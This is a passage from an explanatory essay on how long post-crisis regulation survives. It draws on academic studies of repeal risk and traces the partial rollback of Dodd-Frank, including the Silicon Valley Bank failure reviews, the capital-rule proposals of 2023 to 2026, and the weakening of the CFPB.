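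Some rollbacks only partly correct a mistake in the original law. Coffee says almost everyone agrees that Dodd-Frank set its threshold for strict supervision of banks too low, at $50 billion in assets. In 2018 Congress raised it to $250 billion. Countrywide, the largest subprime mortgage lender before the 2008 crisis, had assets between those two thresholds when Bank of America bought it. Some increase was probably a correction, but that doesn't justify one this large. A rollback also shouldn't be assumed to be a correction by default, because researchers who count repeals of US laws find that repeals follow party politics more than problem-solving.

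### Where Romano and Coffee disagree

Romano and Coffee disagree about whether crisis laws are hard to undo, and both cite the Sarbanes-Oxley rule on internal controls. Coffee says regulators and Congress quickly cut the rule back. Romano says it took eight years and an act of Congress to exempt even the smallest companies. The statute did not change during those eight years, but the SEC spared those companies the auditor's attestation by postponing it. Romano can fairly reply that much of what the agencies did was a response to pressure from Congress, and that a postponed rule still leaves companies unsure whether they will have to comply.

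Romano and Coffee agree more than they seem to about why some laws are hard to undo. Romano blames the many points at which someone can block a bill in Washington. Coffee argues that Europe's post-crisis rules survived for a similar reason, because no single party controls the European Union and a lobbyist who wins over the French or German government still hasn't won over Brussels. He thinks the United States is different because one party can win control of Congress and undo what the other did. How hard repeal is in the United States therefore depends partly on how often one party controls the whole government and how large its majorities are.

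They also disagree about whether revision is good. Romano expects a crisis law to contain mistakes, so she wants Congress to revisit it. She says explicitly in her 2024 article that the Iron Law doesn't imply that more regulation is always bad. Coffee worries more about losing the useful provisions along with the mistakes.

Romano may be right that statutes are hard to repeal, and Coffee may also be right that agencies will delay, soften or stop enforcing the rules under them. Dodd-Frank required regulators to restrict bonuses that encourage bankers to take excessive risks. Coffee reported that by 2018 they had proposed rules twice but adopted none, although the provision was still law. In a case like this, the hazard rate would be low for the statute but high for its practical effect. If Romano and Coffee are both right, the result could be worse than either predicts alone, with firms still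 paying to comply with a law's clumsy requirements after its useful ones have stopped working.

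## How often laws are repealed, and when the risk is greatest

Coffee expects the hazard rate of a crisis law to start low and rise as the public loses interest, while Romano expects it to stay low because Congress is slow to revisit legislation. Political scientists have measured when legislatures repeal and amend laws, and one economist has followed state policies for up to a century. None of these researchers looked only at post-disaster rules. They also counted different events, from the removal of one clause to the end of a whole policy, so the risks they report differ by a factor of thirty or more.

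### The ten-year peak

The risk that Congress will repeal any part of a landmark federal law rises for about five Congresses, or ten years, after the law passes, then falls for the rest of the law's life. Jordan Ragusa, a political scientist at the College of Charleston, found this pattern in a 2010 study, which he described in LegBranch's *The Likelihood of “Repealing Health Care”*. He took the laws enacted from 1951 to 2006 from a list compiled by political scientist David Mayhew, and used a legal database to record when Congress formally repealed any part of each one.

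The rise in the risk of repeal fits Coffee's account, in which opponents wait until the public has lost interest. The later fall fits it less well, because the industry is still lobbying in a law's fifteenth year. Congress took 11 years to revise the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, one of Romano's examples of delay, and it was most likely to repeal part of a landmark law at about that age.

Ragusa counted a law as repealed if Congress removed at least one of its provisions, so a long law runs a higher risk than a short one. In the same post he applied his model to the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health-insurance law, which he estimated to have 1,300 provisions. He put the chance of some repeal in the next two-year Congress at 52 percent if Republicans won only the House, and 59 percent if they won the Senate too. If they controlled the whole government after 2012, the chance in the Congress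 that followed would be 69 percent. He attributed these figures mainly to the law's length. If every provision had the same independent chance of repeal, 52 percent for the law would mean a chance of about 1 in 1,800 for each provision. Real provisions are not independent, but the calculation shows how much the estimated risk depends on whether the researcher counts laws or provisions.

A count of repeals can also miss amendments that seriously weaken a law. Republicans won control of Congress and the White House in 2016 after campaigning against the Affordable Care Act for years, but failed to repeal it. Instead, they cut the penalty for not having health insurance to zero, as Ragusa recounts in *Undoing Past Policies*. A list of repeals would not include this change, even though the requirement to buy insurance had lost its force.

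The same essay draws on *Congress in Reverse* (2020), a book by Ragusa and Nathaniel Birkhead of Kansas State University. *Congress in Reverse* found that repeals are most likely within ten years of a law's passage and that the probability then drops sharply. Yet the essay's leading examples of successful repeal all came much later. In the 1990s a Republican Congress ended the national speed limit after 21 years, the main federal welfare program after 61, and the central restrictions of Glass-Steagall after 66. All three laws came out of the Great Depression or the 1973 oil shock. Even a low annual risk of repeal adds up over decades. If the risk is 1 percent a year after a law's tenth year, the chance of repeal in the following 50 years is about 40 percent.

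### Party strength and repeal

No government publication lists the laws that Congress has repealed. For *Understanding when and why Congress repeals laws*, Ragusa and Birkhead (2015) built their own list for 1877 to 2012 from newspapers, reference books and other texts of each period. They then fitted a survival model, which estimates how much each condition raises or lowers the risk of repeal. Their journal article, *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization*, describes repeals as long-term contests between two "teams", the parties, and notes that a Congress that passes many laws does not necessarily repeal many.

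Repeal depended most on whether the majority party was ideologically united and whether it had recently won control of Congress after a long time in the minority. Both conditions made repeal more likely, since a party long out of power has a backlog of laws it wants to undo, and a united party gives its leaders more power to force votes. The two conditions also reinforced each other. For the Republicans who took over Congress in 1995, the model predicts that an increase of one standard deviation in unity would have roughly tripled the probability of repeal, raising it by 208 percent. For a party that had held both chambers throughout the previous decade, greater unity made no difference. According to Ragusa, control of the White House and both chambers by one party was only a weak predictor of repeal.

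These results may partly explain why the risk of repeal peaks at ten years. The coalition that wrote a law is usually still in power right after it passes, and opponents need several elections to replace it. The risk then falls because the opponents, once in power, repeal the laws they most wanted to remove. If so, a law's age matters mainly because it tracks how many elections have passed, and a forecaster would learn more from the opponents' chances of winning power than from the average risk at each age.

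Ragusa and Birkhead found little evidence that Congress repeals laws to fix problems. Ragusa calls legislators' claims to be removing defective laws "cheap talk". This weakens the idea that long survival means a law works well, or that repeal means it didn't. But newspapers and histories mostly record big political fights, and a list of repeals built from them would probably leave out a quiet correction to a badly drafted clause. The finding therefore applies to major repeals and is weak evidence about the minor repairs that Coffee and Romano both expect.

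Tax laws were among the most likely to be repealed, and Congress often repealed wartime laws soon after the war. Post-disaster rules also come out of an emergency, but the danger they address usually continues. Ships keep sailing after a ferry sinks, for example, so legislators can't justify dropping inspections by saying the danger has passed.

Repeals are also harder to pass than other legislation. For the book, Ragusa and Birkhead sorted every bill introduced in Congress over 60 years into repeals, amendments, reauthorizations, spending bills and new laws. Repeals were the least likely to pass either chamber, even after the researchers adjusted for other features of the bills. Ragusa explains that a repeal makes legislators choose between the current law and the situation before it, which leaves little to bargain over. An amendment can be revised until enough of them agree. Firms that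 want relief from a safety law therefore have another reason to ask for an amendment, besides Coffee's point that it attracts less attention.

### Amendments in the United States and Europe

Researchers disagree about whether a law lasts longer when one party passes it alone. In *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, Maltzman and Shipan (2008) studied when Congress amends significant laws and found that laws written by diverse coalitions were less durable than those written by strong, unified ones, which can protect what they pass. Ragusa (2010) studied repeal and found that laws passed under divided government lasted longer than those passed under unified government, but only when he followed them for long enough.

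Both may be right. Brenner and Fazekas (2021), in *Can impact assessments tame legislative drift?*, conclude from earlier research that a unified government's laws are safer for the first few years and at greater risk afterwards. The studies also count different things. Maltzman and Shipan include amendments that strengthen a law, so some of the laws they count as less durable may have become stricter.

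Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell studied how long federal programs last, which differs from how long laws last because a program can end while the statute behind it remains. According to Brenner and Fazekas, the three found that programs were more at risk when the ideology of the governing party changed, and that the size of its majority mattered less. Programs also lasted longer when the economy was doing well, perhaps because the government had more tax revenue to spend on them. That explanation would not apply to most safety rules, which cost firms more than they cost the government.

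Brenner and Fazekas examined more than 2,500 laws that France, Hungary, Italy and the United Kingdom enacted between 2006 and 2012. They recorded every modification, whether it tightened or loosened the law. They use "legislative drift" to mean changes that later majorities make to a law's text, which is unrelated to policy drift. In their largest model, legislatures modified 591 of 2,660 laws at least once during 90,780 law-months, where a law-month is one month that a law remained unmodified. The rate was 0.65 percent a month, or about 7.5 percent a year. The risk of modification in the United Kingdom was more than twice that in the other countries.

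The risk that a law would be modified for the first time was highest in its first 20 to 30 months and then fell steeply. Brenner and Fazekas infer that European laws stabilize sooner than American ones, which take about ten years. But they followed each law for at most seven years, so they could not have detected a peak in year ten. They also counted small technical amendments, which legislatures may need to make soon after a law takes effect.

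The hazard stayed roughly flat when they counted all modifications, not only the first, which suggests that laws did not become more secure as they aged, at least in their first seven years. The hazard of a first modification probably falls because the laws that are easiest to change are changed early and then no longer counted. If the hazard in Ragusa's data falls for the same reason, a vulnerable law does not become safe just by reaching its tenth year.

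The study also bears on Romano's complaint about haste. Laws that had an impact assessment, a formal study of a proposed law's likely effects, were 32 to 42 percent less likely to undergo a first modification at any given time, depending on what else the model took into account. Brenner and Fazekas don't claim that the assessments caused the difference, since governments may skip them for the laws most likely to need changing. Laws that spent longer in parliament were modified slightly more often, though the link was weak and varied between countries. A long debate may be a sign that a law has determined opponents. If the results also hold for crisis laws, passing a law quickly may do less harm than passing it without studying its effects.

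### Survival and counterfactual effect

All these studies examine whether a law lasts, but none compares the outcome with what would have happened if the law had never passed. Suppose 100 transport ministries order yearly hull inspections after a ferry sinks, and 90 still require them 20 years later. The survival rate is 90 percent. Suppose also that 70 of 100 similar ministries that had no sinking require the same inspections by year 20, because insurers and neighboring countries pushed for them. The counterfactual effect, meaning the difference the original decision still makes, is then only 20 percentage points. If half the original orders had survived and only 5 of the other ministries had adopted inspections, the survival rate would be lower, at 50 percent, but the effect would be larger, at 45 points.

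The survival rate helps predict whether ferries will be inspected in 20 years, while the counterfactual effect measures how much the sinking changed things.

The effect of passing a law is hard to estimate because the proposals that pass are not a random selection. A popular proposal is more likely to pass, more likely to stay in force, and more likely to be adopted later if it fails the first time. Comparing every successful proposal with every failed one would therefore attribute the effect of a proposal's popularity to the vote.

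The economist Zach Freitas-Groff got around this problem by using close referendums in US states. If a proposal needs 50 percent of the vote, one that gets 50.4 percent is probably much like one that gets 49.6, but only the first becomes law. Bad weather in one county could have reversed either result. In a regression discontinuity design, the researcher estimates how the later outcome varies with the vote share on each side of the threshold, then measures the gap between the two estimates at the threshold. This gap is the effect of passing, provided that campaigns can't control the vote precisely enough to land just above the threshold.

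Freitas-Groff traced whether more than 800 state policies were in force in the years after voters passed or rejected them. The votes all took place since 1900, and their results were within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing. According to the abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* (2023), passing a referendum made a policy over 40 percentage points more likely to be in force 20, 40 or even 100 years later. After 100 years, just under 80 percent of the policies that had narrowly passed were in force, compared with just under 40 percent of those that had narrowly failed.

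The day after the vote, the share of narrow winners that are law is 100 percentage points higher than the share of narrow losers. A century later, the gap is about 40 points. Repeal of winning proposals accounts for a little over 20 points of that decline, or about a third. The rest comes from losing proposals that governments adopted later, mostly within the first few years or decades.

Freitas-Groff estimates that the effect of a narrow win on whether a policy is in force has a half-life of about 50 years. If the winning policies had been lost at a constant rate, that rate would have been about 0.2 percent a year, and the policies themselves would have had a half-life of roughly 300 years. A forecaster who confused the two half-lives would be wrong by a factor of six. The effect also doesn't fade at a constant rate. If it did, the gap between narrow winners and narrow losers would be 25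 percentage points after 100 years, but Freitas-Groff observed a gap of 40. He found that the decline slows greatly after the first few decades, and he estimates that a narrow win adds at least 100 years on average to the time a policy is in force.

That average is less certain than the gap, because it is extrapolated beyond the data. Even the result at 100 years can only come from referendums held before the mid-1920s, since the policies in the more recent votes haven't yet had a century in which to be repealed.

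*Dynamic Regression Discontinuity* (2023) explains that when elections recur, comparing places that narrowly approved a measure with places that narrowly rejected it also captures the effect of later votes. A 2010 method by Cellini, Ferreira and Rothstein, which economists use widely in research on local public finance, can remove their influence. It assumes that passing a policy has the same effect on the first attempt as on any later one. Using that method, Freitas-Groff estimated that a successful campaign has an effect of about 60 points if nobody would otherwise try again. He describes the assumption as fairly strong, but he is more confident that starting a campaign nobody else is pursuing has a much larger effect than tipping a vote already on the ballot.

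Which estimate better fits a post-disaster rule depends on where the rule came from. Romano argues that after a crisis, Congress usually adopts proposals that people have promoted for years. Those people would have kept trying without the crisis, so the lower estimate seems closer. The higher estimate may be closer if investigators find a danger that nobody had noticed and propose a new remedy.

Freitas-Groff also checked whether policies last only because they are too trivial for anyone to repeal. He rated each policy's impact on a five-point scale and looked at official forecasts of its effect on state finances, and neither measure predicted persistence. Leaving out policies that had arguably become obsolete made the effect larger. The results were similar across topics and for both left-wing and right-wing policies. Smaller samples of congressional legislation and foreign referendums,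 covering shorter periods, showed a similar pattern.

### Applying the estimates to post-disaster rules

A post-disaster rule could easily be less durable than a typical referendum policy. Freitas-Groff has too few policies in any one area, such as pollution, to tell whether that area differs from the rest, but he found that policies were less likely to persist if they affected many people directly or had received heavy news coverage. He thinks policies persist mainly because public attention fades, so a subject that people continue to care about gets more attempts at change.

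Freitas-Groff measured coverage from before the election campaign, to capture how much interest a subject attracts in ordinary times. Many disaster rules deal with subjects that almost nobody followed before the accident, such as the brakes on oil trains. These rules would count as obscure by his measure even if the accident was famous, so his result implies that they would last longer. Nuclear safety rules would be more exposed to repeal, because newspapers cover the subject even in quiet years. Low public interest may also protect a safety rule less than it protects a state referendum policy, since a company that dislikes a safety rule can lobby the agency directly, while changing a referendum policy often requires someone to organize a new statewide vote.

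Freitas-Groff counts a policy as in force if any version of it is, even a weaker one, and this matters more for safety rules. By that standard, Section 404(b) of Sarbanes-Oxley has survived, although Congress and the SEC have exempted thousands of companies from it. He also found hints that policies are less persistent when they are easy to adjust. In Congress, proposals that failed often passed later in a weaker form, and he found something similar for taxes. Safety rules contain many adjustable numbers, such as size thresholds, inspection intervals and deadlines. A survival rate near 80 percent should therefore be read as an upper estimate of how much of a rule's original protection remains.

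Post-disaster laws also tend to pass by wide margins. Congress passed Sarbanes-Oxley almost unanimously, for example. In a simulation, Freitas-Groff found that for proposals with more than 55 percent support, the effect of passing was about a quarter smaller after 100 years, because popular proposals would often have passed later anyway. This reduces how much difference passing a popular post-disaster law makes, but it doesn't make the law any more likely to disappear.

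These studies mainly follow statutes, programs and referendum policies, so the largest gap in the evidence is on agency regulations. Freitas-Groff mentions research on presidents' executive orders that found an even lower repeal rate than he did, which is surprising, since a president can cancel an order with a signature. But that research doesn't show whether another president would have issued the same order anyway. Unlike safety regulations, many executive orders also impose no direct cost on any company, so often nobody has much reason to ask for their removal.

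Regulations probably face their greatest risk earlier than statutes do. Opponents of a statute need a majority in Congress, usually a united one, while opponents of a regulation may need only a new president who appoints sympathetic officials. Since 1953, one party has held the White House for more than eight years in a row only once, from 1981 to 1993. Most regulations will therefore come under the other party's control within eight years, and one issued at the end of a president's term may do so within months.

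## The Dodd-Frank Act from 2010 to 2026

Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act almost entirely with Democratic votes, by 60 to 39 in the Senate and 237 to 192 in the House. By January 2017, when the act was six years old, Republicans controlled both chambers and the White House. According to Ragusa's figures, the risk of repeal is still rising at that age. Congress amended the act in 2018 but left most of it in place, and regulators have done most of the loosening since. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, investigators had a rare chance to examine whether a rollback had done any harm.

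### What the act required

In 2008 many banks had too little capital and liquidity. Capital is funding from a bank's owners, which the bank doesn't have to repay. A bank that pays for $100 of loans with $95 of deposits and $5 of capital can lose $5 before it owes more than it owns. Liquidity is a bank's ability to pay people who want their money now, which depends on holding cash or assets it can sell quickly.

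The act required the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, to set stricter standards for every bank holding company (a company that owns a bank) with at least $50 billion in assets. These standards covered capital, liquidity, risk management and "living wills", which are plans for winding up the company if it fails. The Fed also had to run an annual stress test, in which it projects each bank's losses in a hypothetical severe recession and how much capital would remain. Since 2020, the Fed has used the results to set part of each large bank's capital requirement, called the stress capital buffer.

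Most of the numerical requirements are in regulations rather than in the act. US agencies took many of them from Basel III, the Basel accord that followed the crisis. Its liquidity coverage ratio, for example, requires large banks to hold enough liquid assets to cover 30 days of withdrawals in a crisis. Agencies can change such numbers without Congress, although the act sets a minimum for capital requirements.

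The act's Volcker rule bans banks from trading for their own profit and limits their ties to hedge funds and private equity funds. The act also created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a council of regulators to watch for systemic risk, and a procedure for closing a large financial firm that is failing without a bailout. It moved much of the trade in derivatives into clearinghouses, which stand between buyer and seller, and made mortgage lenders check that borrowers could repay. Regulators had to write nearly 400 new rules to carry out the act.

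### The 2018 law

In December 2014, Congress used a spending bill to remove most of a provision that would have forced banks to move some derivatives trading out of their insured subsidiaries. President Obama signed the bill.

The Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act made the larger change. The Senate passed it by 67 to 31 in March 2018 and the House by 258 to 159 in May. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act (P.L. 115-174)*, the law raised the threshold at which the stricter standards apply automatically from $50 billion to $250 billion in assets. Banks with between $50 billion and $100 billion no longer had to meet those standards, except for the requirement to have a risk committee. Banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion automatically faced only the Fed's stress tests, but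 the Fed could apply the other standards to them.

The law also exempted most banks with less than $10 billion in assets from the Volcker rule. Small banks that met a simple leverage ratio, which compares capital with total assets, could skip the more complicated capital rules, and small lenders could satisfy the mortgage rules more easily. Some provisions helped consumers, for instance by letting them freeze their credit reports.

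House Republicans had wanted much broader changes. In June 2017 the House passed the Financial CHOICE Act, which the Congressional Research Service describes as calling for widespread changes across the financial system, but the Senate never passed it. Republicans never held more than 52 Senate seats in that Congress and needed 60 votes to end debate, so they had to write a bill that some Democrats would accept. Seventeen members of the Democratic caucus voted for the bill that passed in 2018. The 60-vote requirement probably saved much of Dodd-Frank that year. It also shaped what Congress did pass, because Democrats from rural states could defend relief for local banks more easily than relief for Wall Street.

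Banks had asked for the higher threshold. In 2015 Greg Becker, the chief executive of Silicon Valley Bank, urged the Senate Banking Committee to raise the existing threshold and said his bank presented little risk to the financial system.

### How tailoring went further

In October 2019 the Fed finished its tailoring rules, which sorted large banks into four categories. Congress had required some of the changes, but the Fed also used its discretion to drop several standards for banks with $100 billion to $250 billion in assets. It also relaxed rules for some banks above $250 billion, which the 2018 law had left under the stricter regime.

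| Size of bank | Before the 2018 law | What the 2018 law required | After the 2019 tailoring rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| $75 billion | Yearly stress tests, liquidity ratio, living will | A risk committee | A risk committee |
| $150 billion | Yearly stress tests, liquidity ratio, living will | Periodic stress tests; the rest at the Fed's discretion | Stress tests every two years; usually no liquidity ratio |
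| $300 billion | Full standards | Full standards | Often a reduced liquidity ratio; some paper losses left out of capital |

The Fed estimated that the rules would lower required capital at large banks by about 0.6 percent and required liquid assets by about 2 percent. Those reductions look small because the very largest banks, which got little relief, make up most of the totals, but they mattered more for the regional banks that received them. Lael Brainard, a Fed governor, voted against the rules because she thought they went beyond what Congress had asked for.

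Supervision changed as well. Randal Quarles, who designed the tailoring rules, was the first person confirmed as the Fed's vice chair for supervision, a post created by Dodd-Frank. In 2018 he predicted that changing the Fed's supervisory culture would be "the least visible thing I do" and also the most consequential, according to a letter from Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). Supporters of the change saw it as fairer treatment for banks.

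### Silicon Valley Bank as a test

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) grew from $71 billion in assets at the end of 2019 to $211 billion two years later. It had put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act* (Once, 2026) reports that 94 percent of the bank's deposits were uninsured and that many of its depositors were technology companies backed by the same investors. In March 2023 the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on securities it had sold and said it needed new capital. Depositors withdrew $42 billion in a day and asked for about $100 billion more the next morning, when regulators closed the bank.

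In April, the Federal Reserve (2023) published a review led by Michael Barr, who had succeeded Quarles. It blamed the bank's directors and managers for failing to manage their risks, and the Fed's own supervisors for not seeing how serious the problems were and acting too slowly on those they saw. It also found that tailoring and a shift in supervisory policy had impeded supervision "by reducing standards, increasing complexity, and promoting a less assertive supervisory approach".

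The review estimated that SVB would have fallen short of the earlier liquidity requirement by about 9 percent in December 2022 and 17 percent in February 2023. A formal shortfall would have been difficult for the bank or its supervisors to ignore. But meeting the requirement wouldn't have stopped the run once it had started, because the requirement is based on withdrawals over 30 days, and SVB's depositors tried to take out roughly 85 percent of their money in two days.

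The change to stress tests is weaker evidence that the rollback mattered. Under the tailoring rules and their transition periods, SVB would have had its first Fed stress test in 2024, a year after it failed. The older rules would have required an earlier test, but SVB might have passed it, because the Fed's main scenarios at the time assumed that interest rates would fall in a recession. The review concluded that tougher requirements would probably have made the bank more resilient but might not have saved it.

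Two other large banks, Signature Bank and First Republic, also failed that spring. Both had between $100 billion and $250 billion in assets, but neither had a holding company, so most of the standards that the 2018 law relaxed would not have applied to them anyway.

### The case against blaming the rollback

SVB's managers made the bad decisions. RegReport's *Bank’s board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023) quotes the Fed's finding that the bank removed its protection against rising interest rates and changed its assumptions to lower its measured risk. Supervisors also had the power to intervene. When SVB failed, it had 31 open supervisory warnings, three times the average for similar banks. According to testimony to the House Oversight Committee (2023), banks, unlike most companies, have a standing workforce of federal examiners whose job is to find unsafe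 practices before they cause a failure. If examiners had found the problems and could force a remedy, a missing regulation can't have been the main cause.

The Fed's inspector general also investigated, and readers of the report disagree about what it says. The Senate Banking Committee letter says that it found tailoring to be a key cause, as Barr's review did. *Silicon Valley Bank failure* (2023), by the law firm Davis Polk, says that it blamed the supervisory staff more sharply, and blamed tailoring for weaker supervision only for the period when SVB had between $50 billion and $100 billion in assets. Both sides have an interest in the answer, since Warren opposed the 2018 law, and Davis Polk advises large banks and once had Quarles as a partner. Even in Davis Polk's reading, tailoring was partly responsible, because SVB was in that range in 2019 and for part of 2020, just before its fastest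 growth.

Law360's *A Tale Of 2 SVB Reports* (2023) criticizes Barr's review for using tailoring and the change in culture to excuse supervisors who should have acted. Barr led the Federal Reserve's supervision when SVB failed, so he had reason to prefer an explanation that traced the failure back to his predecessor.

In September 2026 the Fed gave a different official account of the failure. Michelle Bowman, who became vice chair for supervision in 2025, had hired the consulting firm Starling to review it again. The Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* explains that internal staff did the earlier review, with limited scope and little time. Bowman (2026) announced the first results in *Speech by Vice Chair for Supervision Bowman on initial findings*. According to Once, the results were that supervisors knew or should have known about SVB's weaknesses by March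 2022, and that a "long-standing culture of risk aversion" made examiners feel safer doing nothing than risking a mistake. Bowman said that tailoring had not caused the delays. She also cleared Quarles, who had left his post in October 2021, before the bank's problems became most apparent.

The timing of Quarles's departure is weak evidence about his influence, because the tailoring rules stayed in force after he left and staff don't drop the habits they learned under one official when the next arrives. Both reviews found that examiners were cautious. Barr's review said that staff felt a "need to accumulate more evidence than in the past", which led some of them to take no action. Starling found examiners who thought inaction was safer. The reviews disagree about whether this caution existed before 2018 or grew under Quarles. The Fed has not released the full Starling report, which might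 show how the firm determined when the caution began.

The new review's independence is also in doubt. Bowman voted for the tailoring rules in 2019. The Senate Banking Committee letter pointed out that Quarles had chaired another Starling report, published in April 2026, and asked Bowman to cancel the SVB review. *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* (Campbell, 2026) describes the preliminary findings as an assessment of the conclusions of three earlier government reviews. The findings include some new work, such as an analysis that found no sign that social media had started or sped up the run, but so far nothing that would overturn the 2023 findings on liquidity.

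The evidence as a whole suggests that bad management was the main cause of SVB's failure, but that the rollback slowed supervision of the bank and made its failure somewhat more likely. The rollback did some harm, but less than critics of the 2018 law usually claim.

### The capital proposals of 2023 to 2026

In July 2023 the Fed and two other agencies proposed tougher capital rules for banks with at least $100 billion in assets, which would have reversed part of the tailoring. The rules would have raised the common equity these banks needed by 16 percent. Regional banks would also have had to subtract paper losses on some of their bonds from their capital, as the largest banks already did. SVB had not had to subtract such losses until it sold the bonds.

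Banks fought the proposal publicly, including with television advertisements. Housing and civil-rights groups also objected to parts of it because they thought higher capital charges on some mortgages would hurt first-time buyers. In September 2024 Barr outlined a softer version. According to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*, it would have raised requirements for the largest banks by 9 percent. The agencies never adopted it.

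In March 2026 the agencies switched from raising requirements to lowering them, withdrawing the 2023 plan and issuing three new proposals. R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026) describes the change approvingly. According to the Federal Reserve's *Basel III proposal, GSIB surcharge proposal, and standardized approach proposal* (2026), one proposal covers the biggest international banks and those with large trading businesses, another covers the extra capital that systemically important banks must hold, and the third covers ordinary lending at most other banks. The opening statement in the Federal Reserve's *Open Board Meeting Transcript* (2026) noted that almost two decades had passed since the crisis and that parts of the regime "may warrant recalibration".

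National Mortgage News' *Basel, G-SIB proposals lower bank capital across the board* reported that the proposals would cut Tier 1 capital, the main measure of loss-absorbing funds, by a cumulative total of close to 6 percent, or $60 billion, for the most systemically important banks. Barr, still a governor, called the reductions "unnecessary and unwise". The investor newsletter *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital* (Gayed, 2026) gives cuts of 4.3 percent for the bank subsidiaries of regional groups and 7.1 percent for banks under $100 billion.

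These cuts would still leave most of the post-crisis increase in place. Large banks' common equity rose from about 5 percent of risk-weighted assets in early 2009 to about 12 percent a decade later. If the largest banks reduced their capital by the full 6 percent, their ratio would fall by about 0.7 percentage points, or a tenth of that increase. According to Gayed, regional banks would also have to start counting paper gains and losses in their capital, a lesson from SVB, with a phase-in from January 2027.

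Bowman told Congress on December 1, 2026 that the Fed expected to finish the rules shortly, but she gave no date. Gayed, citing the Fed board's meeting notice, reported that the board had scheduled the final vote for December 10.

### Stress tests, leverage and supervision

Besides proposing looser capital rules, the agencies eased a leverage requirement for the most systemically important banks in November 2025. They did so because, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies issue final rule to modify certain regulatory capital standards* (2025), the old version discouraged low-risk business such as trading US government debt. There was a reasonable case for the change, since a leverage ratio requires the same capital against a Treasury bond as against a risky loan.

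Banks had also complained for years that their stress-test results jumped from year to year for reasons they couldn't see. Their trade associations sued the Fed over this in December 2024. In April 2025 the Fed proposed averaging the results over two years, and in February 2026 it froze banks' existing stress capital buffers until 2027 while it considered comments on its models (Federal Reserve, 2026). *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the board approved the final changes by 6 to 1 on September 30. The Fed will now invite comments on its models and scenarios every year.

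Averaging two years of test results delays changes in capital requirements but doesn't lower them in the long run. Suppose one year's test implies a buffer of 3 percent and the next year's implies 5 percent because the bank has taken more risk. Under the new method the buffer is 4 percent, so the bank holds less capital than the latest test implies it needs. If the risk then falls, its buffer will stay too high for a year. Publishing the models lets outsiders find errors in them, but it also lets banks learn which risks the test will miss.

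In its response to the new SVB review, the Fed told examination teams to report every month any matter on which they were unsure whether to act. That addresses the hesitation both reviews described. But Once reports that Bowman has also cut the Fed's supervision division by about 30 percent. Another federal bank regulator has cut the fees that pay for its examiners by 25 percent for 2027. In a speech on the Federal Reserve website, Bowman argued that SVB's dozens of open warnings proved that more findings do not mean better supervision. A smaller staff that concentrates on the largest risks could do better than a larger one that writes up everything, but nobody will know whether it does until examiners next face a bank like SVB.

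The Fed is also preparing to adjust its fixed-dollar thresholds every five years. Policy drift usually weakens rules, but a fixed threshold strengthens them over time, because inflation and growth push more banks over it each year. Indexing would stop that and remove one of the industry's better arguments for raising thresholds in a single large step, as Congress did in 2018.

### Why a second crisis tightened so little

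The 2023 bank failures were among the largest in US history. Regulators proposed a wave of new regulation in response, as Coffee's work might suggest they would, but little of it lasted.

One reason is that the government stopped the crisis quickly. It protected all of SVB's depositors, including those above the usual $250,000 insurance limit, and the economy avoided a recession. Few voters lost a job or a home, so the rescue removed most of the pressure for reform.

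Warren and other Democrats introduced a bill to restore the standards that Congress had relaxed in 2018, but Republicans controlled the House and the bill did not advance. In June 2023 the Senate Banking Committee voted 21 to 2 for a narrower bill that would let regulators recover pay from executives of failed banks. The full Senate never voted on it.

That left the agencies, which did not have enough time. They published their capital proposal in July 2023, 16 months before a presidential election, and the rules in GAO's sample took about four years on average. An ambitious rule started in the second half of a presidential term is likely to be unfinished when a new administration takes office.

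The proposal was also a poor match for the crisis. Most of it carried out a 2017 international agreement on how large banks measure their risks, including losses from trading and from operational failures such as fraud. This fits Romano's pattern, in which a crisis brings forward a plan that officials already had. SVB failed because of interest rates and uninsured deposits, so opponents were largely right to argue that the proposal had little to do with it. The part that survived into the 2026 plan, on paper losses, was the most relevant to SVB's failure.

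The election only partly explains the outcome. Opposition from banks and doubts among the Fed's own governors had already led Barr to cut the proposed capital increase for the largest banks to 9 percent before the election. The change of administration then turned this smaller increase into a decrease. Disagreement about what had gone wrong made the reversal easier. If supervisors had caused the delay, as Bowman maintained, the natural remedy was to change supervision rather than require more capital.

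### The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has lost more of its practical force than any other major part of Dodd-Frank, although the law that created it remains in place. Congress tried to make the bureau hard to undo. Its money comes from the Federal Reserve, so it doesn't need a yearly appropriation. Congress also gave the director a five-year term that a president could cut short only for misconduct or neglect. The Supreme Court struck down that limit on removal in 2020, so each new president can now replace the director at once.

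In February 2025 the acting director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, Russell Vought, told staff to stop most of their work. Within weeks the bureau dropped several lawsuits, including one against Capital One over savings accounts and one against three large banks over fraud on the Zelle payment network. In April it told staff to halve examinations and tried to dismiss about 1,500 of its roughly 1,700 employees. A federal judge blocked the dismissals, and the case was still in the courts in early 2026.

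Congress then weakened the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau without amending its duties. In May 2025 it used the Congressional Review Act to cancel the bureau's cap on overdraft fees at large banks and its rule extending supervision to payment apps. The bureau's main defense had been its protected funding from the Federal Reserve. In July Congress cut the maximum the bureau could draw by nearly half, in a budget bill that needed only a simple majority and therefore no Democratic votes.

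Dodd-Frank doesn't fit Coffee's expectation that rules with identifiable victims will outlast rules against systemic risk. Bank customers who pay overdraft fees are identifiable, yet they have lost more protection than the public has lost through the cuts in bank capital requirements. A likely reason is that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's work depends on one official deciding to bring cases, while capital requirements keep applying until several agencies agree on a replacement.

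### A ledger of the main provisions

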